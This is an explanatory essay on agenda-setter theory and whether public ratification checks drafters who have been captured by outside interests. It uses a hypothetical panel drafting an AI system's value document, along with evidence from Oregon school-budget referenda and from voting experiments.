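# Whether public ratification neutralizes influence over a few drafters

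## What does it mean to influence the drafters of a text that others must approve?

A small group usually writes the first draft of a constitution, regulation or professional code, and a larger group then comments on it, amends it or votes on it. In 1787 a few dozen delegates met in private in Philadelphia, drafted the United States Constitution without consulting the public, and sent it to the states for approval. Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount, in *The Citizen as Founder*, rank this last step among the document's most important innovations. In 1946 a handful of American officials in the occupation administration wrote the first version of Japan's constitution in just under a week.

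Dividing the work between drafters and voters is practical, because a whole nation can vote on a text but can hardly write one. The division also helps anyone who wants to shape the result, since a few drafters may be easier to win over than the many people who must approve the text. Whether influencing the drafters succeeds depends on how ratification affects that influence. Ratification might undo it, because voters whom nobody has won over can reject the text. Or it might leave the influence in place and add public approval to it.

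### Drafters, ratifiers and capture

A drafter is a person who helps write the text that others will comment on or approve. A ratifier is a person or body that must approve the text before it takes effect, or whose comments the drafters must consider first. Ratification, in a broad sense, covers every stage after drafting at which a wider group comments on, amends, approves or rejects the text. Scholars of constitutions often use the word more narrowly. *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount, 2009) uses a scheme of five phases (drafting, consultation, deliberation, adoption and ratification), in which ratification is only the last. The broad sense better suits a question about influence, because someone might notice a skewed draft and act on it at any stage after drafting.

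The same body can be both a ratifier and a drafter. A commission drafted Afghanistan's 2004 constitution in relative secrecy, with foreign advice. The draft then went to the president's office, and from there to a large assembly, the Loya Jirga, for debate and adoption. The president's office was a ratifier of the commission's draft, but if it changed any of the text, it was also a drafter of the version the assembly received.

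Capture is influence that makes drafters serve an outside party's aims instead of those of the people they write for. The outside party might offer money or a later job, help choose who sits on the panel, or provide years of friendly contact and useful expertise. A drafter who is persuaded by a good argument that a different clause would serve the public better has not been captured, because they are still working for the public. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish capture from honest persuasion, since a captured drafter will normally offer public-spirited reasons too.

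Drafters can also serve their own interests with no outsider involved. Ginsburg and colleagues treat self-dealing as one of the two central issues in constitution-making: a legislature or executive that helps write the text may enlarge its own powers. In *Ulysses' bonds*, Michel (2016) formally models a similar conflict between politicians who want a government free to enrich them and citizens who want one that cannot take their property. Ratifiers face much the same problem whether drafters are self-interested or captured, because either way the drafters' aims differ from their own. Research on self-interested drafters is therefore relevant to captured ones too. One difference is that an outsider must spend resources to capture a panel and will do so only if the likely gain is worth it.

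Elite targeting means persuading or pressuring the few people who draft or administer a text, rather than the public. It appeals mostly because there are far fewer people to influence. A panel of seven that decides by majority needs only four votes to settle a text's wording. If 20 million people vote in a referendum and 45 percent of them favor a measure, its supporters must change just over a million minds to win. The panel members' names, employers and ambitions are also known, so an outsider can find out what would influence each of them.

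The figure of four depends on the panel's own voting rule. Michel notes that a simple majority raises the risk of one actor dominating the drafting, while a unanimity rule encourages members to hold out for concessions. Under unanimity, an outsider who had captured a single member could block any text, but one who had captured four would still need the other three to agree before the panel could adopt a draft.

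### What ratifiers can do

Ratifiers' powers over a draft vary a good deal. The weakest, at least on paper, is the right to comment without a veto. The drafters must receive the comments and perhaps answer them, but they make the decision. Elkins and colleagues describe consultation on constitutions as a top-down process in which elites show their work and ask for reactions; it can still correct a draft that is far out of line with what people expect. Citizens sent 61,000 proposals to Brazil's Congress when that country was writing its constitution. With so many proposals, someone has to decide which deserve attention, and this is often the drafters or their staff.

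In a second form, a group deliberates and sends recommendations to an authority that can accept or decline them. Its members, who may be ordinary citizens chosen by lot, meet over days or months to hear witnesses and argue. Their conclusions carry more weight than scattered comments because they are the considered judgment of a group, but they usually have no legal force.

A yes-or-no vote lets ratifiers veto a draft but not change it. According to Ginsburg and colleagues, this is the most common way for the public to take part in constitution-making, normally through a referendum on the whole finished document. The drawback, Elkins and colleagues point out, is that voters face "a highly circumscribed and aggregated set of choices". Someone who likes nine chapters and detests the tenth can only accept or reject all ten together.

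Legislatures and constituent assemblies (bodies that voters elect to make a constitution) can often amend a text before voting on it, which is the fullest of the four powers. Ratifiers who amend a text temporarily become drafters, so an outsider may have reason to try to influence them too.

These forms do not rank simply from weakest to strongest. Members of the public who comment on a draft can suggest any wording but cannot require its adoption, while voters in a referendum can block the text but cannot propose a better one. Many processes also combine several forms. Ginsburg and colleagues coded how 460 national constitutions from 1789 to 2005 came into force, and found that more than one kind of body took part in slightly more than half of them.

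### A panel of seven

In a hypothetical case, a panel of seven people drafts a value document for a widely used AI system. The panel decides by majority, and an outside party has won over four of its members. The public must approve the document in a vote before it takes effect.

A value document is a written statement of how an AI system should behave and what it should value, such as a constitution, a model specification or a code of conduct. Developers can use it to create and grade the system's training data, and to tell the public what behavior they intend.

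Suppose the outside party is a group of companies that build products on the system. They want the system to side with the business deploying it whenever that business and the product's user want different things, but most of the public wants it to side with the user. The three uncaptured members agree with the public, but the other four can outvote them.

A small drafting panel is realistic. Speaking only for himself in a talk at Yale Law School, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution for Anthropic's AI system Claude, said that "a very small number of people" currently write such documents, with input from others across the organization. Frazier (2026) warns in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* that biased actors could capture them. The public vote is hypothetical, since, as Frazier also observes, no democratic process for these documents exists yet.

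McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, expect governments to try to regulate AI constitutions for three reasons, two of which also explain why private parties might target such a text. First, the document comes before the generation of training data, training and evaluation, so a single edit can affect everything a later model learns. Second, it is written in plain English, so a political staffer with no technical training could mark it up. The third reason, that a politician can point to an amendment as an achievement, would hardly attract the companies in the example, which would prefer that nobody noticed their influence.

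### Two views of what approval does

James Harrington, an English political theorist, set out the more reassuring view in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656). He imagined two girls sharing a cake, with one dividing it and the other choosing a piece. The first girl cuts the cake in half because her friend would take the larger piece if she cut it unevenly. Harrington thought a whole republic could run on this principle, with a senate of the wiser few to debate and propose laws and an assembly of the people to accept or refuse them. The scheme is attractive because a greedy divider would cut as fairly as a generous one.

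Applied to drafting, the argument is that the four captured members can deliver nothing to the companies if the public votes the document down. Michel makes the same point about constitutions. A bargain that fails to win ratification is worthless to the people who struck it, so they have to consider the ratifiers' interests while they are writing. Since nobody has captured the voters, the four must find a text that a majority prefers to whatever would follow a rejection. If most people want the system to side with users, a draft that openly sides with businesses will fail. The companies might win a few small concessions on points that voters do not care about. Companies that foresaw this would not pay much for four seats on the panel, and might not try at all. Ginsburg and colleagues call this a downstream constraint, meaning a limit that drafters feel early because they expect a judgment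 later.

The opposing view starts from the choice that voters get. The American political scientist Schattschneider (1957) wrote in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He reasoned that political opponents rarely agree on what the issue is, because whoever settles that also settles which conflicts people will fight out and which will never come up. He was writing about national politics and offered the idea as a perspective, not a proven result, but it fits a drafting panel well. The seven could write any of a vast number of documents. The four choose one, and the public then compares it with the consequences of saying no. There may be a hundred versions that a majority would like better, but none of them is on the ballot. If the public says yes, the companies get their text, and critics will find it harder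 to attack because voters endorsed it than if a panel had simply imposed it. Elkins and colleagues expect a fair degree of inertia once a first text exists, and they think the public is likely to take the least part in the drafting phase, which is a further reason to examine that phase closely.

Harrington's cake is less reassuring as a model for ratification. The girl who chooses can take either piece, including the one the divider hoped to keep, but voters who reject an unfair draft do not get a fair one instead. They get the fallback, which is whatever stays in force after a rejection, and it may be worse for them than the unfair draft. Harrington also did not want the people to be able to repair a bad proposal. He admired Sparta, where in his account the people voted on proposals but never debated them, and he blamed popular debate for the ruin of Athens. His ratifiers would have had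 a yes-or-no vote, the kind in which the drafters' choice of a single alternative matters most.

Both sides assume that drafters look ahead to the vote and write something that can pass, but they disagree about how much room that leaves. If the public would accept only a narrow range of documents, a captured panel and an honest one will write nearly the same thing. With a wider range, the captured panel can choose a version that suits the companies. Ginsburg and colleagues conjecture that inertia and agenda setting probably give people at the early stages disproportionate influence, but that those people may anticipate what later ones want, which would soften the effect. In Michel's model, a referendum can restrain drafters but fails when uncertainty is high, as it often is when countries write constitutions.

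A high approval rate does not show whether the need for ratification constrains drafters. Someone who thinks it does would expect voters to approve nearly every draft, because sensible drafters do not submit texts that will lose. A follower of Schattschneider would expect the same, because voters with no better alternative on offer will often settle for what they get. Deciding between these views requires comparing the approved text with both the text that drafters who shared the voters' aims would have written and the text that the captured drafters would have written if they had needed nobody's consent.

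Drafters can gain more freedom over the text in four ways. First, they can use the fallback, which is what would follow a rejection. The less the ratifiers like it, the worse the draft they have reason to accept. Second, drafters can control the options by keeping a popular alternative from reaching a vote or by tying an unwelcome clause to several welcome ones. Third, they can frame the choice through the wording of the question, the official summary and the campaign, all of which affect what voters believe they are approving. Fourth, they can write the text from which comment and amendment begin, and its provisions stand unless someone succeeds in changing them.

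## How far can captured drafters go when voters can only say yes or no?

How far captured drafters can go depends mostly on the fallback, which is what takes effect if voters say no. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works out the relationship for local public spending, where an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget and residents vote on it. Romer and Rosenthal call this official the agenda setter and assume that nobody else can put a rival budget on the ballot. Economists often expect politics to produce the spending the median voter wants, because two candidates competing for votes would both move toward it. When one official controls the proposals, no competitor pushes the budget toward what the median voter wants, and that voter cannot keep saying no until a better budget arrives.

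The setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model wants the largest budget that voters will approve, but need not be corrupt. A superintendent, for example, may sincerely believe the town would be better off spending more on its schools. The model applies equally well to a captured panel.

### The agenda-setter model

The simplest version has one issue and one vote. Everyone turns out, the drafters know what the voters want, and the voters know how both the draft and the fallback would affect them. Every possible text is a point on a line. The median voter's favorite is at m, the fallback is at q, and the drafters' favorite is at s. Each voter votes yes if the draft is at least as close to their own favorite as the fallback is, and no otherwise.

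Suppose the fallback q is below the median voter's favorite m, the drafters' favorite s is above m, and the drafters propose a text at x, above q. The point halfway between the fallback and the draft is (q + x)/2. Voters whose favorites lie above that point are closer to the draft and vote yes, while those below it vote no. Half the electorate is on each side of m, so the draft passes as long as (q + x)/2 ≤ m, which means x ≤ 2m − q. The highest draft that can pass is therefore as far above the median voter as the fallback is below. If s is within that limit, the drafters propose it and get exactly what they want. Otherwise they propose 2m − q, which passes.

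*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) restates the rule that, when the fallback is 0, the party with the veto gains from any proposal up to twice its own ideal.

The panel of seven with four captured members could write a document that falls anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. At 0, the AI system takes the user's side in every disagreement with the business deploying it, and at 100 it always takes the business's side. The companies behind the four captured members want 100. The median voter, at 50, wants the system to side with users when their money, health or privacy is at stake, but would let the business decide small matters such as tone or topic.

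| Fallback | Drafts that a majority would accept | Outcome with captured drafters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 90 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 50 | only 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 |

If the fallback, the document already in force, is at 40, the four captured drafters can move it to 60 at most. If it is at 10, where a business can hardly keep its own banking assistant on the subject of banking, they can move it to 90. A fallback of 10 helps the companies most, even though they dislike it more than anyone, because the voters dislike it too. If the fallback is at 50, the four gain nothing, because voters would reject any move toward the companies.

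An honest panel would propose 50 in either case, and voters would approve it. Capturing the panel therefore gains the companies 10 points when the fallback is 40, but 40 points when the fallback is 10. Harrington's argument that nobody would pay much for seats on a panel whose proposal needs voter approval holds in the first case but looks doubtful in the second.

The damage in the model is also limited, because the median voter's side can always keep q by voting no. With informed voters, one issue and one vote, the outcome can be no further from her favorite than q was, a distance of |m − q|. Drafters may get past this limit when they can combine many issues or hold several rounds of voting, or when voters know little about what they are choosing. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, modeled votes in which only the setter knows for certain what a rejection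 would bring. Lupia (1992) looked for the conditions under which well-organized minorities who control the agenda can use ballot measures for their own benefit.

The exact formula also depends on voters judging texts by distance alone. Romer and Rosenthal give an example in which a highway department wants to replace a bridge and three residents vote on the cost. The residents differ in how much overspending they will tolerate, so the deciding voter changes with the condition of the old bridge and is not always the one in the middle. It is still true that the worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one that a majority will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, all three residents would prefer to spend less than the sum that passes. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge would not depend on the state of the old one.

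### Keeping a proposal off the ballot

In the last row of the table, the fallback already favors the companies. Suppose the document in force is at 70. A majority would accept any revision between 30 and 70, and an honest panel would propose 50. The captured four prefer 70 to anything lower, and anything higher would fail, so their best move is to propose nothing. This gatekeeping leaves the median voter 20 points from the document she wants. She would end up equally far from it if the fallback were 30 and the four persuaded her to accept a draft at 70.

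Requiring the panel to put something to a vote does not solve the problem, because the four could submit a draft at 95, watch it fail and keep the document at 70. Voters would appear to have checked the panel by rejecting an extreme text, but the companies would have the result they wanted. An honest panel can also misjudge the public and lose, so we can't tell from a failed vote alone whether the panel was captured. A failed vote is more suspicious when the drafters, or those who had influence over them, were content with the fallback.

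Letting other people make proposals would address the cause more directly. In *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem*, Cho and Duggan (2007) studied bargaining over options on a single line, without one permanent proposer. They proved that as the participants become very patient, the set of proposals that can pass shrinks toward the median voter's ideal point. Captured drafters therefore owe much of their room to depart from that point to their monopoly on proposals.

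### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon was a good place to test the model because state law, not the school board, set the fallback. Without a vote, a district could collect tax up to a limit that started from its 1916 spending and grew by 6 percent a year. Any larger budget needed the voters' approval. The 1916 base varied widely and was zero in many districts. In 1978, Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test of whether officials were using the fallback as a threat. If they were, districts with a low 1916 base should spend more than otherwise similar districts. If the median voter's wishes settled the budget, the base should make no difference.

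Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analyzed 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. After controlling for family income, the local tax cost of schooling and the number of students per household, they found that districts whose funding after a "no" vote would fall just short of that amount proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than districts just above it. That was a difference of more than $100 per student, given an average first proposal of $957. The threat of closure was credible, since schools in some districts had closed for months after voters rejected a budget.

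The margins of victory in Oregon also fit the model, with first proposals averaging a yes vote of about 53.5 percent. A setter who pushes as far as voters will accept should barely win, whereas an honest panel that proposes the median voter's favorite against a terrible fallback should win easily, because many voters on the fallback's side of the median would still prefer the draft. Officials unsure of turnout might have aimed for something other than a bare majority, so this is supporting evidence at most.

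Of the 111 districts, 42 lost their first vote, which would not have happened if setters had known exactly what voters wanted. Voters who said no seem to have won few concessions. Sixteen districts resubmitted the identical budget, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2 percent. All 42 eventually passed a budget, 25 on the second attempt, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. Ladha and colleagues suspect that more supporters turned out, and some opponents changed their minds, as the closing of the schools came nearer.

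Voters behaved as if their schools received no state aid, although that aid averaged about $229 per student. Had they counted it, they would have seen that nearly every district was above the shutdown threshold. The drafters' power therefore depends on the fallback voters believe they face, which may be worse than the real one.

This evidence supports the effect of the threat of closure more strongly than it supports the exact formula. Once turnout is uncertain, the theory makes no clear prediction about how proposals should vary among districts above the threshold. The researchers who tested the model had also invented it, and the districts they compared may have differed in ways they did not measure. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) studied Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 and found that the characteristics of the median voter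 and the decisions of school boards and administrators both helped explain spending. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992), a study of 544 New York districts, found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximizers, while proposals in small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted.

### Committees in the laboratory

Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, ran experiments in which one participant had a monopoly on what a voting body could consider. They were testing the economist William Niskanen's theory of budget-maximizing officials, which Romer and Rosenthal had also used. Under this theory, the monopolist should choose his or her favorite among the options that beat the status quo, and the others should pass it. Instead, the monopolists had to bargain. Controlling the agenda gave them a strong position but did not let them impose the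 option they liked best.

Perhaps the voters refused proposals they thought were greedy, even when accepting would have paid them slightly more. Relying on such resistance would be risky. In a later experiment, reported in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy let a chair decide the order in which a committee voted on a series of proposals. The chairs used this power for their own benefit, and the members punished them only weakly, because chairs were also more likely than others to return a favor.

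Unlike an electorate of 20 million, the members of a small committee can also negotiate with the proposer by saying what they will refuse, and the proposer may have to deal with them again. A participant who controls the agenda for an afternoon's experiment loses little by being fair, but a captured drafter who hopes for a job with one of the companies has a reason to take everything the voters will allow. Eavey and Miller's result is therefore more reassuring about a small ratifying assembly than about a national vote on a captured draft.

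### When drafters are unsure of the voters, or can try again

Drafters rarely know exactly where the median voter stands. Suppose the fallback is 10 and the captured four know only that she is at either 20 or 50. The highest draft that can pass is 30 if she is at 20 and 90 if she is at 50. A draft at 30 passes in either case and gains them 20 points. A draft at 90 gains them 80 points if she is at 50 and nothing if she is at 20. Evdokimov (2024) derives the general form of this choice between a safe and a bold proposal in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*. In this example, drafters who care only about their average gain should propose 90 whenever they think the chance that she is at 50 is better than one in four. Uncertainty can therefore make drafters more cautious, but it can also lead them to propose a draft that fails and leaves everyone with a poor fallback.

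If the drafters can return with a new text after each rejection, voters have a reason to wait. A median voter at 50 who expects the next draft to be at 30 will compare today's draft with 30, not with the fallback of 10. Since 30 is 20 points from her favorite, she will accept nothing above 70. The four get 70 from her, where a single vote might have given them 90. If her possible positions were 30 and 50, the safe draft would be at 50, so a voter at 50 could hold out for her favorite. Economists call this effect the Coase conjecture. A monopolist selling a durable product cannot keep the price high if patient buyers expect a cut.

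The right to revise can also help drafters. In the first example, it raises the four's average gain if they think the median is probably not 50, because they can try a bold draft and still have another chance if it fails. If they think the median probably is 50, the right to revise lowers their average gain, because they would do better with a single bold proposal they could not revise.

These examples treat the electorate as a single voter. Evdokimov's main results concern a group in which each member has private information about how large a change would be desirable and the proposer can see how each member votes. If approval takes at least two yes votes and the members are equally well informed, the proposer may recover the whole advantage, even with unlimited revisions. A member who believes conditions favor a large change expects the others to believe so too and to vote yes. If she alone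 votes no, she delays the vote and then faces the same proposal again. She therefore gains nothing by voting no, although the members might gain by refusing together.

One member with much better information can have more influence, because the proposer treats her no vote as reliable information and may offer a compromise. Requiring more yes votes can then help the proposer. Suppose the well-informed member prefers 50 and expects a compromise at 30. She accepts any draft up to 70, which is as far from 50 as 30 is. Under a stricter voting rule, the compromise must also satisfy members who want less change, which might lower it to 25. She likes 25 less than 30, so she will now accept a draft as high as 75, and the proposer gains if enough other members also vote for it.

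Evdokimov calculates the most the proposer could get, but the same model allows many other outcomes. The results also apply better to an assembly with recorded votes than to a secret national ballot.

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found another way for a proposer to benefit from several attempts, which they call leapfrogging. Suppose the fallback is at 0, the drafters want 100, and the median voter is at either 40 or 60. The drafters open with a modest draft at about 20. A voter at 40 accepts it because she prefers it to the fallback and expects only extreme drafts to follow. A voter at 60 rejects it, which reveals her position. The drafters then propose 100 and stick to it, and she accepts because 100 is closer to her than 0. With these numbers, leapfrogging is better for the drafters than a safe draft at 80 if they think she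 is more than 75 percent likely to be at 60. But the paper also describes outcomes in which the proposer starts high, concedes quickly and loses most of the advantage. The outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

The number of attempts also matters. Rosenthal and Zame (2022), in *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters*, allowed exactly two proposals and found that the setter never does worse than with one, though voters sometimes gain too. A limit on resubmissions can preserve drafters' power because it guarantees that the last vote will again be a choice between their text and the fallback.

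### Choosing the fallback in advance

If the drafters' power comes from a bad fallback, an obvious remedy is to set a better one before they start work. It does not have to be perfect. With the median voter at 50, a fallback of 45 lets captured drafters reach 55, and a fallback of 55 lets them keep 55 by blocking any change. Both outcomes are 5 points from the median, compared with 40 when the fallback is 10. In the model, if whoever chooses the fallback misjudges the median voter by a few points, the outcome is no further than that from the median.

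In 1987, Oregon voters approved a "safety net" that let a district whose budget failed carry on at roughly the previous year's level. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, compared school budgets before and after the change and found that it sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening something worse. Because the rule changed for the whole state at once, this is better evidence of the fallback's effect than a comparison between districts with different histories. The, safety net also let voters reject a budget and accept the fallback instead. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987), 19 districts used it after budget defeats that August, and another 18 did so after votes on September 15.

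The new fallback caused problems too. Mathis (1989) reported in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* that 48 districts had fallen into the safety net by May 1989. Josephine County's schools, perhaps the worst off in the state, had $800,000 less revenue than two years before. The district had laid off 65 employees, had no art, music or physical-education teachers, and for a time stopped all its school buses. Even if a fallback is close to what the median voter wants when the state adopts it, prices and needs can change until it no longer is, and the drafters then regain their leverage. A fallback written for a value document would also need regular review, because the abilities and uses of AI systems change quickly.

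Some rules that sound strict on drafters would give them more power. In the 1970s Congress considered making federal programs justify their whole budgets from zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies, because few legislators would let a valuable program lose all its funding, and an agency could use that threat to win a larger budget. Similarly, if an AI system's value document expired unless the public approved a new one, voters who feared having no document would accept many drafts they would otherwise reject.

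The panel should not choose the fallback, since captured members would pick one that the public dreads or one that the companies already like. The developer should not choose it alone either if it shares the companies' interests. A legislature could choose it, or the voters could in an earlier ballot, as Oregon's did. But that earlier decision also needs drafters and has its own fallback. Oregon's voters, for example, approved the safety net when the alternative was a system under which schools could close. Companies that understood the model would try to influence whoever wrote the fallback rule, but they would then have to win over two groups, and approach the first before knowing what the second might propose.

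Writing a good fallback text is also much of the panel's job, and a legislature that could write one the median voter likes would hardly need the panel. The legislature could instead specify that if voters reject the draft, the panel loses its monopoly and other groups may propose texts. Voters could then reject a draft at 90 in the hope of something near 50, even with a document at 10 in force in the meantime. The new groups would need to be independent of the companies and of the first panel. *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control* (Eavey, 1987) reports experiments with three-person committees in which simply duplicating the body that makes proposals was not enough.

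## How much power comes from choosing, bundling and ordering the options?

In the one-issue model, voters compare a draft with the fallback on a single scale, which limits how far captured drafters can go. When a document covers several questions, drafters can also win votes by pairing a clause that voters would reject with one they want.

Suppose the panel of seven writes two new clauses for its value document. One forbids the AI system to pass on a user's private data, and the typical voter values it at +5 compared with the fallback. The other lets the system steer users toward the deploying business's own products without telling them, and the same voter values it at −3. In separate votes, the privacy clause would pass and the steering clause would fail. Bundled into a single vote, they are worth +2 to her, so she accepts both. The companies could go further, because a bundle containing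 the privacy clause will pass as long as the typical voter values the rest of it above −5.

The privacy clause can help pass an unpopular provision only while voters have no other way to get the clause. If they could adopt it in a separate vote, it would soon be part of the fallback and would no longer win votes for anything bundled with it. Captured drafters therefore have a reason to keep popular measures off the ballot until they need them to pass unpopular ones.

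A government can even bundle the vote on a text with a vote on its own survival. In 1995, members of Italy's lower house proposed more than 150 amendments to a budget. The prime minister made the budget a question of confidence, so rejecting it would have meant rejecting the government, and the house passed it without the amendments (Dahm and Glazer, 2015, *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting*).

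Bundling can also build a majority for clauses that most voters oppose. The table shows how three groups of equal size value two clauses.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | +4 | −1 | −6 |
| Clause 2 | −1 | +4 | −6 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 | −12 |

Each clause alone fails by two groups to one. The package passes by two to one, even though group C loses twice as much as the other two gain. But if group C lost only 1 from each clause instead of 6, the same package would do more good than harm, and most people would call it a reasonable compromise.

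### Majorities that go in circles

When voters disagree about several questions at once, there may be no text that a majority prefers to all the others. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three voters, here called Ana, Ben and Cara, and four options, w, x, y and z. The options could be four versions of a value document, with z as the fallback. The drafters like w best, then x, then y, then z.

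| Voter | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | z | w | x | y |
| Ben | x | y | z | w |
| Cara | y | z | w | x |

Ana and Cara prefer w to x. Ana and Ben prefer x to y. Ben and Cara prefer y to z. All three prefer z to w, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

If voters compare each proposal only with the text then in force, the drafters can lead them around the cycle by proposing y, which beats z, then x, which beats y, and then w, which beats x. After three majority votes, the group has replaced z with w, a text that every voter likes less.

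McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that majority-vote cycles can reach almost any text. His model treats each possible text as a point in a space with two or more dimensions, one for each question, and assumes that voters prefer texts closer to their own favorites. Unless those favorites happen to be balanced around a text that no majority would vote to replace, some chain of majority votes leads from any text to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. Someone who controls the agenda could in principle lead the voters to his own favorite text, however extreme.

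The agenda setter's power depends heavily on how the voters behave, though. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) list what the result assumes: the agenda setter knows everyone's preferences, the voters act on differences they barely notice and don't look ahead, and there is no limit on the number of votes or on how far apart the proposals can be.

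Drafters may need many votes to move a text far from the center. In two dimensions, a median line has no more than half the voters on either side of it. Feld and colleagues use the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line, to measure how far the voters are from balancing around a center. Their geometry implies that one majority vote can move the text away from the yolk's center by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the radius is 2 units, drafters need at least ten votes to move the text from 10 to 50 units away from the center. Moving it toward the center is much easier.

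Some electorates do have a text that no majority would vote to replace. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978) found that, in laboratory committees with fixed preferences, the theory that groups choose this kind of stable option predicted their decisions better than rival theories did. Deliberation before a vote may also make cycles rarer, if it leads people to agree on the main question.

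### Voters who look ahead

Voters who know which proposals are coming can vote based on the outcome each vote will lead to. Shepsle and Weingast (1984) studied drafters who must announce the whole sequence of proposals before the first vote. Under that rule, the drafters cannot get an option that the fallback "covers". The fallback z covers an option w if a majority prefers z to w and every option that beats z also beats w. In the example, only y beats z, and y also beats w, so the drafters cannot get w.

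The drafters can still get x by announcing that x will face z first and that the winner will then face y. If z wins the first vote, y will beat it in the second, and if x wins the first vote, it will beat y. The first vote is therefore effectively a choice between x and y, and Ana and Ben choose x, although a majority would rather keep z than adopt x.

An early paper, *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), concluded that the rules for building an agenda constrain what a majority can end up with. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* finds that constraint weaker, because Congress and many committees use kinds of agenda that the earlier theory left out. With these included, the setter has more influence, even over strategic voters. Strategic voters' foresight also depends on knowing what other people want. According to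 *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information*, when committee members are unsure of each other's preferences, an option that would beat every other head-to-head can lose even if nearly everyone on the committee likes it best.

A rule about voting order does more to limit the drafters. Feld and colleagues note that Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally brings in the status quo, z, last. Whatever survives the earlier votes must then beat z directly, and only y can do that, so the drafters are back to making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

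### Why three rounds can give the drafters everything

Ali and colleagues drop the requirement to announce the agenda. In each of a fixed number of rounds, the setter proposes a text and the voters choose between it and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and only the last round's winner takes effect. The setter can adapt each proposal to the results so far, but she cannot commit in advance to a proposal she would not want to make when its round came. The voters know how many rounds remain and foresee how the setter will use them.

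Foresight gives the voters no protection in the example, even though it helps protect them when the agenda is fixed. The table shows the final text for each starting point and number of rounds.

| Text in force | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

In the last round, the drafters propose the text they like best among those a majority would accept over the current one. If the current text is z, they propose y, and if it is y, they propose x. If it is x, a majority would accept either w or z, and the drafters propose w because they prefer it.

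With two rounds left and z in force, the voters know that rejecting today's proposal will lead to y. The drafters propose y now. If it passes, they will replace it with x in the last round. So the voters are really choosing between x and y, and Ana and Ben vote yes to get x.

With three rounds left, the drafters again begin by proposing y. If the voters reject it, z stays in force with two rounds to go, and the final outcome will be x. If they accept it, y is in force instead, and the final outcome will be w. Ana and Cara prefer w to x, so they vote yes. The drafters propose x in the second round and w in the third, and the same two voters pass both for the same reason. Ana votes for y in the first round, even though it is her last choice, because she can see that she can no longer get her first choice.

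All three voters would have been better off refusing everything and keeping z. But in the last round Ben and Cara would both gain by accepting y, so Ana cannot count on them to refuse it. To keep z, the three would need an agreement they could enforce on each other. Ali and colleagues do not settle how much such voting blocs would weaken the setter.

The general result depends on a condition the paper calls manipulability. A set of options is manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favorite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. If that holds and there are enough rounds, the setter gets her favorite whatever the fallback is. With a finite list of options, one round fewer than the number of options is always enough. Each extra round lets her add one more improvement to the chain, which can end only at a text that she and a majority cannot agree to improve. Under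 manipulability, her favorite is the only such text. A small change to the example breaks the condition. If Cara preferred x to w, a majority would refuse to go from x to w, and the drafters would get x however many rounds they had.

The condition normally fails on a single line, because every text between the median voter's favorite and the setter's favorite is a stopping point. It also fails in two dimensions if the setter's favorite lies outside the area that the voters' favorites span. It almost always holds with three or more dimensions and voters who judge by distance, because a majority nearly always likes some small sideways shift that leaves the text about as far from the setter's favorite as before. The setter can then add a small move toward her favorite and keep that majority.

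This makes bundling useful even when nobody disputes the extra issue. If the panel really wants to favor businesses over users, it may gain by also reopening two settled questions, such as how the system discusses politics and how cautious it is with medical advice. The paper finds that adding a third issue can help the setter even if the fallback on that issue is already exactly what she wants.

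Money has the same effect in any number of dimensions. Suppose three voters each hold $30 and the setter holds nothing. She proposes taking Cara's money, then Ben's, then Ana's. Without the last step, Ana would keep $30 and the others would have nothing, so Ben and Cara will support the whole sequence for a few cents each. The paper proves that when q of n voters must agree, the setter can take everything in n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. That is three rounds under a simple majority or two-thirds rule, and ten if 90 of 100 voters must agree. A higher threshold adds rounds, but she can still take everything unless a voter has a veto.

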